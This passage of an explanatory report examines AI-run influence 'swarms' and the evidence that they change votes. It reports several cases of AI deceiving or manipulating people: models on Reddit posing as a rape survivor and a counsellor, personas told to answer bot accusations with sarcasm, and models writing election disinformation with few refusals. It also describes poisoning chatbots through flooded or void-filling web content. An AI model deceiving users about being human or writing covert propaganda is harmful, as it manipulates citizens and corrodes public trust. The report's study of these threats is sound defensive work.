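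They expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text, words its key ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is rare in training data and mostly confined to one country. The Pravda network's English pages fall far short of the last condition because they compete with most of the internet. A swarm might not meet the second, because its personas would vary their wording to avoid looking like copies. A crude copying network could therefore be better at grooming models than the swarm in the *Science* article, unless developers remove the duplicates.

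### What chatbots find when they search

Most of the alarm about Pravda comes from tests of chatbots that can search the web. Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots in early 2025. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33.5% of answers, identified them as disinformation in 48.2%, and were inconclusive in the rest. Sadeghi and Blachez also wrote that 3.6 million articles "are now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems", but that figure matches the estimate of how many articles the network publishes in a year, not a count of how many any chatbot has used.

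Three later audits produced very different figures. They are *LLMs grooming or data voids?* by Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), and a study summarised in Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026).

| Audit | Answers tested | Subject of the questions | Share repeating the claims |
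|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | From ten chatbots | False claims on Pravda sites | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 416 from four chatbots | Broad and very narrow Kremlin claims | 5% |
| GDI | 256 from two models | Contested claims with little or no mainstream coverage | About 70%, including answers that disputed them |
| Greene and Shapiro | Nearly 90,000 from five models | Kremlin narratives and general news about Ukraine | Under 10% |

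The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap. Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids, subjects that reliable sources barely cover, so searches return whatever else exists. In their audit, 34 answers cited Pravda sites, almost all in response to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories. They argue that if grooming had worked, such citations would have appeared across all kinds of questions. They also criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters and for not publishing the full set.

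GDI looked for data voids. It asked, for example, whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, as Russian state media had reported. GDI considers the report false. Over eight attempts, Mistral Large's answers ranged from a plain yes to saying there was no evidence. Claude Sonnet 5 attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it had found only Russian state sources. When they repeated a contested claim, Mistral's model presented it as true 48% of the time and Claude 28%.

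The two explanations overlap, because an operator can create a data void by inventing an event that no reliable outlet will report. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, describes grooming as an attempt to exploit data voids. The large audit by Greene and Shapiro is evidence against the stronger claim that flooding the web has already changed what chatbots usually tell people about Ukraine.

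*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study of Latvia's 2026 election, fits neither explanation well. It examined 18,263 answers from four AI assistants. Sources that hostile states owned or influenced appeared in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. They appeared most often on well-documented topics, where there is no void to fill. The Pravda network supplied only 1% of those citations, and most of the rest came from open Russian state media and institutions. The researchers mainly blame the way assistants choose sources in Russian. They found the answers generally factual.

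Blocking known propaganda sites may not stop a chatbot from repeating their false claims. When GDI excluded 191 of these sites from Claude's searches, the number of answers drawing on them fell from 30 out of 34 to one. The number agreeing with the false claim hardly changed, although the test was too small to be conclusive. The same claim may still appear on sites that nobody has blocked. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes Pravda links in Wikipedia articles and in Community Notes, the corrections that users write on X.

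### Harassment

A harassment campaign can push someone out of politics without changing anyone's mind. Suppose a councillor who supports the tram gets three hundred hostile messages in a weekend, apparently from different residents. One mentions her daughter's school. When she answers a complaint, the next twenty messages mock her answer. Whether she believes the town hates her or knows the messages are fake, she may decide not to stand again.

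Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to harass politicians, dissidents, academics, whistleblowers and journalists with fake public anger. They fear that victims will leave public life before anyone can show that the anger was artificial. They cite no study for this. AI would make it affordable to write tailored abuse for people too obscure to interest a troll farm, such as town councillors.

The attack would fail if the councillor could easily block it, for instance by accepting messages only from people she follows. But she would then stop hearing from most of her constituents, which might help the operator almost as much as the attack itself.

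### Distrust, and the trouble with warnings

Schroeder and colleagues expect that as people learn how many accounts may be fake, they will trust platforms and each other less and retreat into private groups or silence. An operator might even welcome being caught, because exposure would add to this distrust. If a newspaper reveals that forty residents in the tram debate never existed, people start to wonder whether the others are real.

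Many of the residents' suspicions will be wrong. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 accounts in the town's online group are fake, and residents recognise 80% of the fakes while suspecting only 10% of the real people. They will suspect 16 fakes and 98 real neighbours, so about six in seven of the accounts they suspect will belong to real people. Someone who wants to discredit a critic can also falsely call her a bot.

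Warning people about swarms can have the same effect as exposing one. Readers who suspect that posts are fake will be harder to fool, but they will also give less weight to real agreement among their neighbours. Alyukov and colleagues cite research suggesting that alarm about disinformation can lower trust in the media, make people sceptical of accurate information and increase support for repressive policies. They add that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their own influence to confuse researchers and justify their budgets, and alarmed coverage helps them do this.

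Publicity for the *Science* article could also make people distrust each other. Readers who believe WIRED's claim that AI disinformation is almost undetectable can't tell which strangers are real, so they may stop listening to all of them. The article explains how exposure can spread distrust but doesn't apply the point to its own warning. Saying nothing would also be risky, because platforms and governments are unlikely to prepare for a threat that nobody describes. A warning would probably do less damage if it told people how common swarms are. In January 2026, that would have meant saying that nobody had documented a full one.

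The withdrawal has a limit. Platforms lose money when users leave, so Schroeder and colleagues expect them to keep the fakery at a tolerable level without eliminating it. This incentive would work best against things users notice, such as spam and abuse. A persona that passes for a friendly neighbour gives users no reason to leave, and may even keep them talking.

### Attention moving to celebrities and elites

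Schroeder and colleagues think that if people stopped trusting strangers, users and ranking algorithms would both rely more on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame, which favour influencers, politicians, celebrities and large brands. A real baker with thirty followers and a worry about parking would look much like the consultant's invented one. Leyton-Brown, one of the co-authors, told UBC that relying on these signals could "make it harder for grassroots messages to break through".

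The shift would be smaller if the baker could prove she was real without being famous. The shift might even help if the attention went to reliable news outlets, though the authors think that depends on how open, varied and transparent those outlets are.

Prominent people can be fooled as well. In Africa, according to Schroeder and colleagues' October study, the minority who are online include many of the journalists, civil servants, politicians and religious leaders who shape national debate. If they judge public opinion by social media, they could mistake faked agreement for the view of the whole country. A radio host might then repeat that view to listeners who have never been online and so could not notice the signs that a machine wrote the posts.

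### Courts, electoral bodies and "emergency" measures

The most extreme outcome in the *Science* article is the public accepting "emergency" measures such as postponing an election or rejecting certified results. Schroeder and colleagues write that this may happen if confidence in electoral commissions, courts and statistics offices falls far enough. Personas could start by raising small doubts. One might ask why her polling station closed early, another might mention a cousin who saw an unsealed ballot box, and a third might compare the official inflation rate with his shopping bill. Deepfakes of invented civic leaders could add to the pressure.

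For swarms to lead to an emergency measure such as postponing an election, doubts about institutions would have to spread beyond people who already distrust them, someone in power would have to want the measure, and courts and officials would have to allow it. A swarm could help spread the doubts and give a government an excuse, but it couldn't postpone an election.

The danger therefore depends heavily on who governs. In their October study, Schroeder and colleagues contrast Mali, where many domestic and foreign groups compete for influence, with Ethiopia, where the state can more easily organise digital campaigns for its own purposes. A government with that ability could create the doubts and then act on them. A less dramatic harm is that people who distrust official information may be less willing to follow public-health advice or take part in peacebuilding.

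Some courts and electoral commissions deserve distrust. If a count really was rigged, citizens who complain about it might post similar stories at similar times, much as AI personas would. A government that wanted to silence them could call them a swarm.

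## What evidence is there that such campaigns change votes?

No study has shown that an AI-run influence campaign changed the result of an election. In experiments, people who agree to discuss politics with an AI often change their opinions, but most of the effect fades within months. In an eight-week trial where the AI had to wait for the subject to come up naturally, it had almost no effect.

### Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign

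Schroeder and colleagues' main evidence about a real campaign is *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023). The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the November election, then asked them afterwards whether they had voted and for whom. Eady and colleagues collected everything posted in the eight months before the election by the accounts these people followed, about 1.2 billion posts, and used Twitter's own lists to find posts from foreign influence accounts. They could tell which posts were available to each person, but not which ones the person read.

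About 1% of respondents, roughly 15 people, accounted for about 70% of the exposures to Russian posts. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 posts from national news organisations and 35 from politicians. Most people had no Russian posts in their feeds in a typical week. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents, so the campaign mostly reached people who were already likely to vote for Donald Trump.

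Eady and colleagues then looked at whether people with more Russian posts in their feeds had changed their minds more. They compared each person's later answers with that person's answers in April, so someone who already wanted a wall on the Mexican border wouldn't be counted as having changed their mind. The questions covered eight policy issues, the person's ideology and vote, and how far apart the two candidates seemed.

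The researchers found no meaningful relationship between seeing the Russian posts and voting for Trump. Seeing the posts was associated with an estimated fall of 0.18 percentage points in his vote, with a 90% interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78. The upper end of that interval is at least as large as Trump's winning margins in some of the closest states, such as Michigan (about 0.2 points) and Wisconsin (0.77).

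The *Science* article summarizes the finding by Eady and colleagues as no detectable effect on "opinions or turnout". The turnout part is less well supported, because the study counted staying at home only within a broader measure that also included switching to the other candidate or to a third party.

"No detectable effect" also does not rule out a small one. For nearly all the opinion measures, the researchers could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary), but political advertising usually has a much smaller effect than that. The researchers did not randomly assign people to see the Russian posts, and the study didn't cover Facebook, Instagram or the hacking of Democratic emails.

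### Too few staff, or too little persuasion?

Schroeder and colleagues treat the 2016 campaign as an example of the limits of human labour. A swarm wouldn't have those limits, so it could write for undecided voters in thousands of communities and keep using the messages that worked.

A less well-known finding by Eady and colleagues fits this reading. 1% of the Russian accounts produced 89% of the Russian content in people's feeds, so an operator who could test many more personas might find more that succeed.

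A sceptic can use the same finding to argue that the agency needed more attention rather than more accounts. It already had plenty of accounts that hardly anyone saw, and AI would add more. By election day, 75% to 80% of exposures came through retweets, mostly by ordinary users, so the campaign's reach depended on real people sharing its posts.

Sceptics can also point to American campaigns, whose advertisements change few votes even though the campaigns have money, local knowledge and professional staff, and can hire as many writers as they need. Eady and colleagues cite an analysis of 49 field experiments that found minimal effects from campaign contact in general elections, and research in which targeted advertising moved vote choice by about 0.7 points. They suggest that the effect of such advertising might be the most that the Russian posts could have achieved.

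The 2016 data can't settle the argument because the agency's labour supply did not change during the study. Comparing the same propaganda outlet before and after its labour became cheap would help.

### A propaganda site that adopted AI

DC Weekly, part of a Russian influence operation, posed as an American news site with invented journalists. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues examined 22,889 articles the site published between April and November 2023 in *Generative propaganda* (2025). Until 20 September, the site copied articles from other outlets, mainly The Gateway Pundit and RT, and replaced the source's name with its own. After that date, it used an OpenAI model to rewrite the articles.

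The researchers know this partly because the operators carelessly left the model's notes in some articles, including a note that the text favoured Republicans and Trump. Other articles included a score for the story's importance, which suggests that the AI also helped choose what to publish.

The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level, even compared with its busier months before the change. The site also covered a wider range of subjects, because the AI could rewrite a neutral article from a mainstream outlet with the slant the operators wanted. Wack and colleagues can't rule out that the operation changed in other ways at the same time.

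To test whether quality had suffered, they showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, choosing ten from before the change and ten from after it. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with the author's main point, with no significant difference between the two periods. Readers also found the site equally credible whichever period the articles came from.

This is good evidence that AI makes propaganda cheaper without making it worse. It doesn't show that the site became more influential, because the researchers had no figures for how many people read it or what they did afterward. The test was also easier than a comparison with human propagandists' own writing, because the site's operators had copied the earlier articles from other outlets.

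DC Weekly's influence also did not depend mainly on its AI articles. Wack and colleagues think these made the site look like a real newspaper, so that it could plant carefully invented stories. One of those stories, that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, spread to tens of thousands of social media users and some members of the US Congress.

### Can readers tell that AI wrote it?

Schroeder and colleagues also cite *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025), for which researchers asked 13 language models, released between 2019 and April 2024, to write material for a fake campaign in Britain. The material included news articles, account biographies, posts and replies. Some claimed that the date of a local election had changed, and others that a member of parliament had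 misused campaign funds. Only three models refused more than 10% of the harmful requests in any category.

The researchers then showed the material to 2,340 people, mixed with items that humans had written for the same purpose, and asked which was which. People labelled the work of nine of the 13 models as human more than half the time. The highest rate was 62%, for Llama 3.

According to the *Science* article, people rated AI falsehoods as more human-like than human-written ones, but on average that was true of two of the 13 models. Newer models would probably do better, and the participants were looking for AI, which people scrolling through a feed usually aren't. But a persona that passes as human must still persuade people, and a reader can be certain that a neighbour wrote a post and still disagree with it.

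### The 2024 elections

Schroeder and colleagues write that AI-supported election interference "is no longer hypothetical" and cite deepfakes in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, but they don't say what effect the deepfakes had.

In Taiwan, after Foxconn founder Terry Gou dropped out of the presidential race, a fake recording had him endorsing another candidate. Microsoft attributed it to a group linked to the Chinese state. Lai Ching-te, the candidate Beijing most opposed, won anyway. In Indonesia, the Golkar party circulated a video in which the former dictator Suharto, who died in 2008, appeared to ask people to vote for its candidates. Indian parties also recreated dead leaders, and fake videos showed two Bollywood actors criticising Prime Minister Narendra Modi.

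In the best-known American case, a robocall imitating Joe Biden's voice told Democrats before the January 2024 New Hampshire primary to save their votes for November. A political consultant ordered the calls, and federal regulators later fined him $6 million. Biden won the primary comfortably as a write-in candidate, though nobody knows how many people stayed home because of the call.

Assessments after the 2024 elections were mostly reassuring. Meta reported that December that AI content accounted for less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated during major elections that year, including those in India, Indonesia and the United States. Meta has an interest in reporting a low figure, and fact-checkers can only rate what they notice. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, looked at 78 election deepfakes from around the world and concluded that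 about half weren't meant to deceive. They thought most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI.

None of this evidence measures an effect on votes. To measure the Suharto video's effect, researchers would need to compare Indonesians who saw it with a similar group who didn't. No deepfake had an obvious, dramatic effect in 2024, but a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

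The evidence on deepfakes is also of little use for judging swarms. A deepfake is a single recording that can't answer questions, remember a voter or try another argument when the first one fails. People made and distributed these recordings much as they would have distributed a doctored photograph.

### What happens when people talk to an AI

Conversational AI resembles a swarm more closely, and the evidence that it can persuade people is much stronger. An early example is Costello, Pennycook and Rand's 2024 experiment, which the *Science* article cites. About 2,200 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed, then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo over three rounds. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

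A later paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), cites research in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs.

Two large studies of political persuasion came out in December 2025, a month before the swarm article, which cites neither. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) appeared in *Science*. Rand and Christopher Summerfield, who also signed the swarm article, helped to lead it. Nearly 77,000 British adults rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 AI models for about nine minutes, and rated the statement again. On average, the conversation moved them about 9 points towards the AI's side, compared with people who had no such conversation. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

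The models were most persuasive when they packed their messages with factual claims. Fitting the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These results weaken the swarm article's claim that tailored appeals would make swarms more effective, although that claim also covers tailoring messages to sound like a member of the group, which these experiments didn't test.

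The most persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to rely on information, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have persuaded people, since telling another model to make up evidence didn't make it more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," Rand said in the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

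In the other study, published in *Nature* as *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had people talk to an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American, 2025 Canadian or 2025 Polish election. In the American experiment, which had about 2,300 participants, an AI that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The effects on opposing voters in Canada and Poland were around 10 points. These effects are larger than those of typical video advertisements. About a third of the effect remained after more than a month.

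The gap between the countries is a reason for caution in applying these numbers to an American election. American voters had been hearing about Trump for nearly a decade, so the AI probably had less new information to give them. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). The researchers used a survey to record what people said about the candidates, and someone whose rating of Harris rose by 4 points could still vote for Trump.

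In 2026 experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, AI models were more persuasive than professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI moved opinions about 14 points in the first two experiments, compared with about 8 for the debaters. Practising against the AI helped the debaters only a little.

The researchers contacted the participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. An operator trying to influence an election this way would do better to hold the conversations in the last few weeks before the vote than to spend a year on them.

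### Do people act on it?

Opinions are an unreliable guide to actions such as voting. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether AI could get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address.

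In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, talking with an AI for about seven minutes raised the share who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first and 19.7 in the second. The AI changed opinions most when it supplied lots of information, but that approach had the smallest effect on signing. Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the increase in signing came mainly from people who already did.

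A swarm might therefore influence an election without changing anyone's mind, by getting sympathetic people to vote. The tram consultant's agents instead tried to discourage supporters from voting, which the petition experiments didn't test. Signing a petition also takes only a minute, while voting can mean registering, travelling and queueing, so a swarm probably wouldn't raise turnout by 20 points.

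### The secret experiment on Reddit

In all of these conversation experiments, people knew they were talking to an AI or had at least agreed to take part in a study. Researchers at the University of Zurich tried something closer to a swarm. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they used AI to post more than 1,700 comments, without users' knowledge, on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it.

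Users of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. The researchers reported in a draft of their results that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human ones. For some comments, they first used another model to infer the recipient's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. According to the draft, no user said they suspected that AI had written the comments.

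This is the closest thing to a field test of persuasive AI personas, but the setting was unusually favourable. People post on r/changemyview because they want to hear the other side, and the forum rewards them for admitting that they were wrong. A delta shows that someone was impressed at the time, but they may not have held the new opinion a week later. The comparison with human comments was also loose, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to receive human or AI replies. The accounts weren't a swarm either, since the researchers said they had checked the comments before posting them.

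The experiment was also unethical. The users hadn't consented, although the researchers told the model that they had given informed consent. The forum banned undisclosed AI comments. The AI posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, and used these invented experiences to try to persuade people, some of whom were discussing their own. A university ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and follow the forum's rules, but its advice wasn't binding.

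The moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended, and they made it public in April 2025. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team agreed not to publish. Outsiders therefore can't check the data, which makes the figure of three to six times weak evidence.

### From a willing conversation to a busy feed

Participants in persuasion experiments are paid for their attention. The AI chooses the subject and has several minutes to make its case without competition from other content. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues call the difficulty of getting people to have such conversations voluntarily a "critical bottleneck".

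Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured how much a chatbot's covert arguments change its users' views. They built a chatbot much like ChatGPT and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against the user's opinion on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used a normal chatbot, and at the end one of those two groups also had a single conversation with an AI that argued openly about basic income.

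| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month, treated as a yes-or-no vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The result for hidden persuasion was only just statistically significant, and the 1-point estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Velez and colleagues had chosen conditions that favored the AI. Their subject was basic income, which many Americans are undecided about and which comes up naturally in conversations about jobs and money, and they paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week. When too few people were hearing about basic income, they added economic news and topic suggestions to the app. Even so, the chatbot never mentioned it to 40% of the group.

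The fact that 40% of people had no such conversation explains only part of the difference. If all of the effect came from the other 60%, it would be about 0.06 standard deviations for them, a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark persuades less than an argument, and the chatbot had to keep its remarks brief to avoid suspicion. Timing may also explain part of the gap, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect straight after it ended.

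A swarm wouldn't face quite the same problem, because its personas can join a group that is already arguing about the tram, while a chatbot has to wait until someone asks about money. Personas can also work together, and the trial didn't test whether an apparent majority persuades people when a single adviser can't.

But a persona has to pass for human, which the chatbots in the experiments didn't. In one of the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues limited an AI to messages of about 50 words and made it wait about a minute and a half before replying, as the human debaters did. The AI lost its advantage over the best human persuaders, and people found it more human-like. A persona posing as a retired bus driver can't answer every neighbour within a second with 300 words of statistics, so it would have to give up much of what made the AI so persuasive. Forty personas might share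 the statistics among them, but nobody has tested whether that works as well.

Short messages have some effect when people read them. In the 2025 study, a single 200-word message from an AI moved opinions by about 7 points, roughly two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. In experiments with 4,829 people, reported in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) found that AI-written messages changed opinions on policies including a carbon tax and a ban on assault weapons. But these people were shown the message as part of a survey, and most of them might have scrolled past it in a feed.

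In the tram referendum, the effect depends heavily on how many voters the personas can get to talk. Suppose the town has 20,000 voters and the consultant's personas get 400 of them into a serious conversation. If each conversation works as well as the open one about basic income, 84 people change sides. If 40% of that effect remains when the town votes a month later, 34 people vote differently, which moves the margin by 68 votes. That would decide only a very close referendum. If the personas could hold the same conversation with half the voters, the margin would move by 1,680 votes.

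With AI, the consultant can offer 10,000 conversations for little more than the price of 400, but residents don't have to accept them, and the tram's supporters can use AI too. The experiments therefore don't settle the dispute about 2016. They support Schroeder and colleagues by showing that AI removes the shortage of skilled persuaders, but the Velez trial suggests that people's attention is still scarce.

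### Changing the subject

An operator may be able to influence politics by changing what people talk about, without changing anyone's opinion. Researchers at Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, some of whom had also studied DC Weekly, tried to measure this in a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Two of them, Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, described the paper in an interview for *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026).

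Researchers followed 11 invented stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, that a Russian campaign called Storm-1516 spread over about a year and a half. The stories accused him or his wife of buying things such as yachts, a Bugatti and a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery. The campaign put each story online and then had influencers repeat it to audiences who were likely to believe it, until ordinary users began to share it.

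The stories were easy to trace because they were so extravagant. For example, almost nobody had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before the campaign did, and it is hard to discuss the jewellery story without using the word "Cartier". The researchers could therefore compare the share of X posts about Zelenskyy that contained a story's telltale word before and after the story appeared. In the week after its release, a story accounted for an average of about 8% of all X posts about him. The researchers also tracked the stories into Google searches.

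This effect is much larger than any found on votes. Linvill argues that it can matter as much as persuasion, because policymakers may mistake what people are discussing for what they believe. A member of Congress who sees the yacht story discussed all week might hesitate to support aid to Ukraine, even if few voters believe the story.

The 8% figure is based on a count of words, which doesn't distinguish belief from ridicule. Posts that debunk or joke about the yacht story contain the word "yacht" too. Any increase in posts could also include some from the campaign's own accounts. The researchers read a large sample of posts to check for anything odd, but the figure still measures only attention.

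Storm-1516 achieved this with invented stories and influencers, without the swarm that Schroeder and colleagues describe. A swarm could add thousands of personas to the second stage, which now relies on influencers. Whether that would raise the share above 8% depends on whether the campaign has too few voices or too few stories that people want to repeat.

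## Have AI swarms been used in real influence operations?

Nobody has publicly documented a full AI swarm in a real influence operation. In their October 2026 study of Africa, Schroeder and colleagues write that there is no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms conducting such operations at scale, and they call these systems "primarily experimental". This wording doesn't rule out smaller or partly autonomous swarms, such as one with fifty accounts or one that needs an occasional instruction from its operator.

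The table places the best-known cases on the October paper's scale, which runs from AI-assisted content (level 1) to swarms that revise their own goals (level 4). Schroeder and colleagues did not rate these cases, so the levels are estimates based on what investigators have published.

| Case | What the software did | What people did | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian bot farm on X, 2024 | Invented profiles, opened accounts, carried out preset actions | Chose the persona types and the actions | 2 |
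| GoLaxy, leaked in 2025 | Profiled targets, rewrote texts, posted from many accounts (by its own description) | Ran the dashboard and maintained the accounts | 2, with claims of 3 |
| Influence-for-hire service using Claude, 2025 | Wrote replies and chose how each persona reacted to posts | Designed the personas and set the political aims | High 2 |
| Doublespeed, 2025 | Ran AI-made influencers on phones | Sold the service to advertisers | Up to 2, with no known political use |
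| Accounts that Puma Shen reported in Taiwan, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Two Chinese operations using ChatGPT, 2026 | Wrote comments and drew cartoons | Planned, prompted and ran the accounts | 1 |
| X's network of 200,000 accounts, 2026 | Unknown for nearly all of them | Unknown for nearly all of them | 1 for the data-centre posts |

### The Russian bot farm

Marcus and colleagues cited the bot farm of 968 X accounts as their example of the threat. According to affidavits summarised by the Justice Department in July 2024, a deputy editor at the Russian state broadcaster RT led development of the software. An officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, later founded a private organisation with the Kremlin's approval and money, and its members had access to the farm.

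The FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024) explains how the software, Meliorator, worked. Its control panel had one tab for "souls", the invented identities, and another for "thoughts", the actions they could take. An operator picked a type of persona, and the software filled in any details left blank, such as location, biography and political views, then registered an account. When X emailed a verification code, the software read it automatically, because the email address was on the operators' server. The operator could then assign a thought, such as sharing a video, to one soul or a whole group.

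The system made limited use of AI, which generated profile photos. The operators also used Faker, a free tool that programmers normally use to fill test databases with made-up people. Several of the posts that the Justice Department described were just videos of Vladimir Putin, including one from a supposed resident of Minneapolis. The accounts could answer private messages but generally avoided it because that required responding in real time. The farm therefore rarely held the conversations that would distinguish a swarm from a botnet.

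The accounts had lasting identities and a shared purpose, so the farm reached level 2. But the FBI describes no way for them to learn from people's reactions. The developers began buying infrastructure in April 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Someone building the same farm today could easily make its accounts better at conversation.

### GoLaxy

In April 2025, a colleague sent Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University a link to 399 pages of Mandarin documents. They came from GoLaxy, a Beijing company founded by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. Goldstein took them to Brett Benson, a Mandarin-speaking political scientist, who was sceptical at first. Vanderbilt later released the archive.

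GoLaxy publicly advertises itself as a firm that analyses data and public sentiment. According to a New York Times report in the AI Incident Database, it claims in the documents that it can also change public opinion with a product called the Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro.

It is hard to tell how much of this the company actually did. Goldstein and Benson write in *The GoLaxy Documents* that it "deploys AI-driven propaganda at scale", and The Record calls its approach "already operational". But the material describing GoPro was apparently a pitch to senior leaders of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to an analysis by the Taiwanese research group Doublethink Lab, reported in The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026). A company making a pitch has a reason to exaggerate. GoLaxy denied the claims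 when the Times asked about them, but pages also began to disappear from its website.

The documents' less flattering details about GoLaxy are more believable. They describe hundreds of humanlike accounts that post, comment and share through a central dashboard, but also list creating convincing accounts in large numbers without detection as a remaining bottleneck. GoLaxy dealt with this laboriously, by assigning a separate person and device to each cluster of accounts. One project was to have at least 100 personas that could converse in Mandarin, Taiwanese and English, but only in ten scripted scenarios. Doublethink Lab confidently linked only four social media accounts to the company, based partly on GoLaxy engineers having followed or befriended two of them.

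The evidence that GoLaxy monitored people is stronger. The files include 170 profiles of Taiwanese politicians and a weekly report covering 634,448 pieces of online content shortly before Taiwan's 2024 election. Benson and Goldstein (2026) write in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* that the company used its profiles to manipulate people through "adaptable AI personas". That would be level 3 if the personas adjusted the campaign as it ran. The dashboard and the scripted scenarios fit level 2 better.

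### The closest case so far

In April 2025, Anthropic, which develops Claude, described the nearest thing to a working swarm. It reported that a commercial service had used Claude to run more than 100 personas on Facebook and X for clients with political aims in several countries. Claude wrote the personas' replies and decided whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. The operators told the personas to respond with humour or sarcasm if anyone accused them of being bots. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral.

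This goes well beyond the Russian farm because the AI made a separate decision about each post. But people designed the personas and set the political aims, and Anthropic gave no sign that the personas shared what they learned or changed the plan when an argument failed. The service therefore probably belongs near the top of level 2, though the bottom of level 3 would also be reasonable because the October paper treats adaptation as a matter of degree and sets no minimum.

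### Doublespeed and the reports from Taiwan

Doublespeed, whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, is a business that manages fake accounts for customers. Marcus and colleagues quote its offer to "orchestrate actions on thousands of social accounts" while imitating human use on physical phones. In December 2025, the technology news site 404 Media reported that a hacker had gained access to the company's phone farm, which was running hundreds of TikTok accounts with AI-made influencers. Many of the accounts promoted products without disclosing that the posts were advertisements.

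That is deceptive marketing, and there is no public evidence that Doublespeed has run a political campaign. It still matters to the forecast because a political client could ask for the same service, and real phones could ease the account-building problem that GoLaxy complained about.

Puma Shen, a legislator from Taiwan's governing party who campaigns against Chinese disinformation, told the Guardian in January 2026 that AI accounts had become more active on Threads and Facebook over the previous two or three months. He said they filled political discussions with claims that people couldn't check, and told young people that the dispute with China was too complicated to take a side on without knowing more. Encouraging neutrality would suit a swarm, since it doesn't look much like propaganda. But the Guardian didn't report how many accounts there were or how Shen knew that AI was running them,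 so its story doesn't establish whether they were a swarm, a botnet or people using a chatbot.

### Chinese operators who used ChatGPT

OpenAI can see what people ask ChatGPT to do, so its reports show how influence operations divide work between people and AI. In June 2025, it described a Chinese operation that faked a consensus on a small scale. The operators had ChatGPT write critical comments about a Taiwanese video game, then an article claiming that the game had provoked a backlash.

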